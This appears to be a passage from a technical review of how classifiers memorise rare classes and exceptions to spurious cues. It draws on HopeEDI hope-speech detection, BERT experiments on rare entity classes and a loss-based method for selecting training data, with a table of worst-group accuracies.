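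When one class is rare, a model can fit the training data by memorising fewer examples. In the extreme case, it could fit HopeEDI perfectly by storing 1,962 comments and labelling everything else "non-hope". Its macro F1 would be 1.0 on the training data but about 0.48 on new comments. If the classes were equal in size, it would have to store half of the data.

Tänzer and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in experiments with rare classes. They removed all but 5 to 95 of the CoNLL03 training sentences that contained a place name. As they kept fewer of these sentences, BERT's score for places fell on the validation data but stayed about the same on the training data, and BERT took fewer passes through the training data to first learn the remaining examples. With fewer than about 25 examples, it hardly ever predicted the class on new text. A model that gets its few training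 examples right but never finds the class in new text has memorised in the strict sense.

As a remedy, they assigned each word to the class with the nearest average, which gives a rare class a representation built from all its examples. With 15 training sentences containing places, this method scored 40 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT. On the complete datasets, F1 rose from 44.1 to 48.6 on WNUT17 but fell from 75.4 to 73.9 on JNLPBA.

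HopeEDI has far more than 25 hope comments, so the class as a whole isn't in this position, but some groups within it surely are, such as hope comments that mention a word found mostly in attacks. Memorisation is most likely in these groups, and measuring accuracy by group could reveal it. The model would classify a memorised group almost perfectly in training but badly in the test set, while classifying typical hope comments well in both. The overfitting that LaBonte and colleagues suspect on CivilComments would produce the same pattern.

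### Using memorisation to choose training data

If exceptions to a cue are the examples a model has to memorise, a measure of memorisation could help find them without group labels. Fazla and Hashemi's method, from June 2026, does this to select a small training set. They tested it on four image datasets but not on text.

The program first trains a deliberately biased model for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass, it gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those where the cue works. It then freezes this model and trains a second one, adding the second model's scores to the logarithm of the biased model's probabilities. Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a typical image and 0.05 on an exception. Before the second model has learned anything, the combined loss is 0.05 on the typical image and 3.0 on the exception.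 Learning the cue again would reduce the loss very little, so the second model has to learn something else.

Each image gets two scores, its average loss under each model. The loss under the biased model shows how badly the cue fits, and the loss under the second shows how hard the image is otherwise. The program splits the images into two clusters by how badly the cue fits, and picks from the poorly fitting cluster first. It fills the remaining places from the other cluster, normally with images from across the range of difficulty when the selection is small. An ordinary model then trains on the selected images. These are the worst-group accuracies:

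| Dataset | All images | Random 10% | Selected 10% | 10% chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (cue: land or water behind them) | 81.2% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Digits (cue: colour) | 56.6% | 1.8% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| Cats and dogs (cue: indoors or outdoors) | 73.2% | 66.0% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| Cars (cue: town or country behind them) | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

The gains are large, though average accuracy on the birds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. Much of the benefit seems to come from better balance. Only 240 of the 4,795 bird photographs are exceptions to the cue, but they can make up half of a 10% selection. When the program selected 80% of the bird photographs, exceptions could make up at most 6%, and worst-group accuracy was only 83.7%. The last column shows results for a simple procedure that takes all the known exceptions and adds other images at random. It does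 equally well on birds and cars. The digits are the best evidence that the difficulty score improves results, although the simple procedure's results on them varied a lot between runs.

The small selection doesn't save computing time either. Computing the scores takes slightly more computation than a full training run on all the images, and the final model trains for as many steps as usual.

It is unclear how well this would work on hope speech. The biased model starts with class-balanced weights, but the update formula replaces them with weights that depend only on the loss. On HopeEDI, the model might therefore drift towards predicting "non-hope", and the hope comments would then be the ones with high loss. They could make up 86% of a selection of 10% of the data, whatever words they contain. Error-based methods such as Just Train Twice have the same weakness.

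Wrong labels are a further difficulty. Tänzer and colleagues detected mislabelled words by their high loss after four passes, with an F1 of 94% to 98% when 10% to 50% of the labels were wrong. They treat a high loss as a reason to distrust an example, while Fazla and Hashemi treat it as a reason to keep one. If a dataset contains both annotation errors and real exceptions to a cue, someone would have to reread the comments to separate them, because the loss alone isn't enough.
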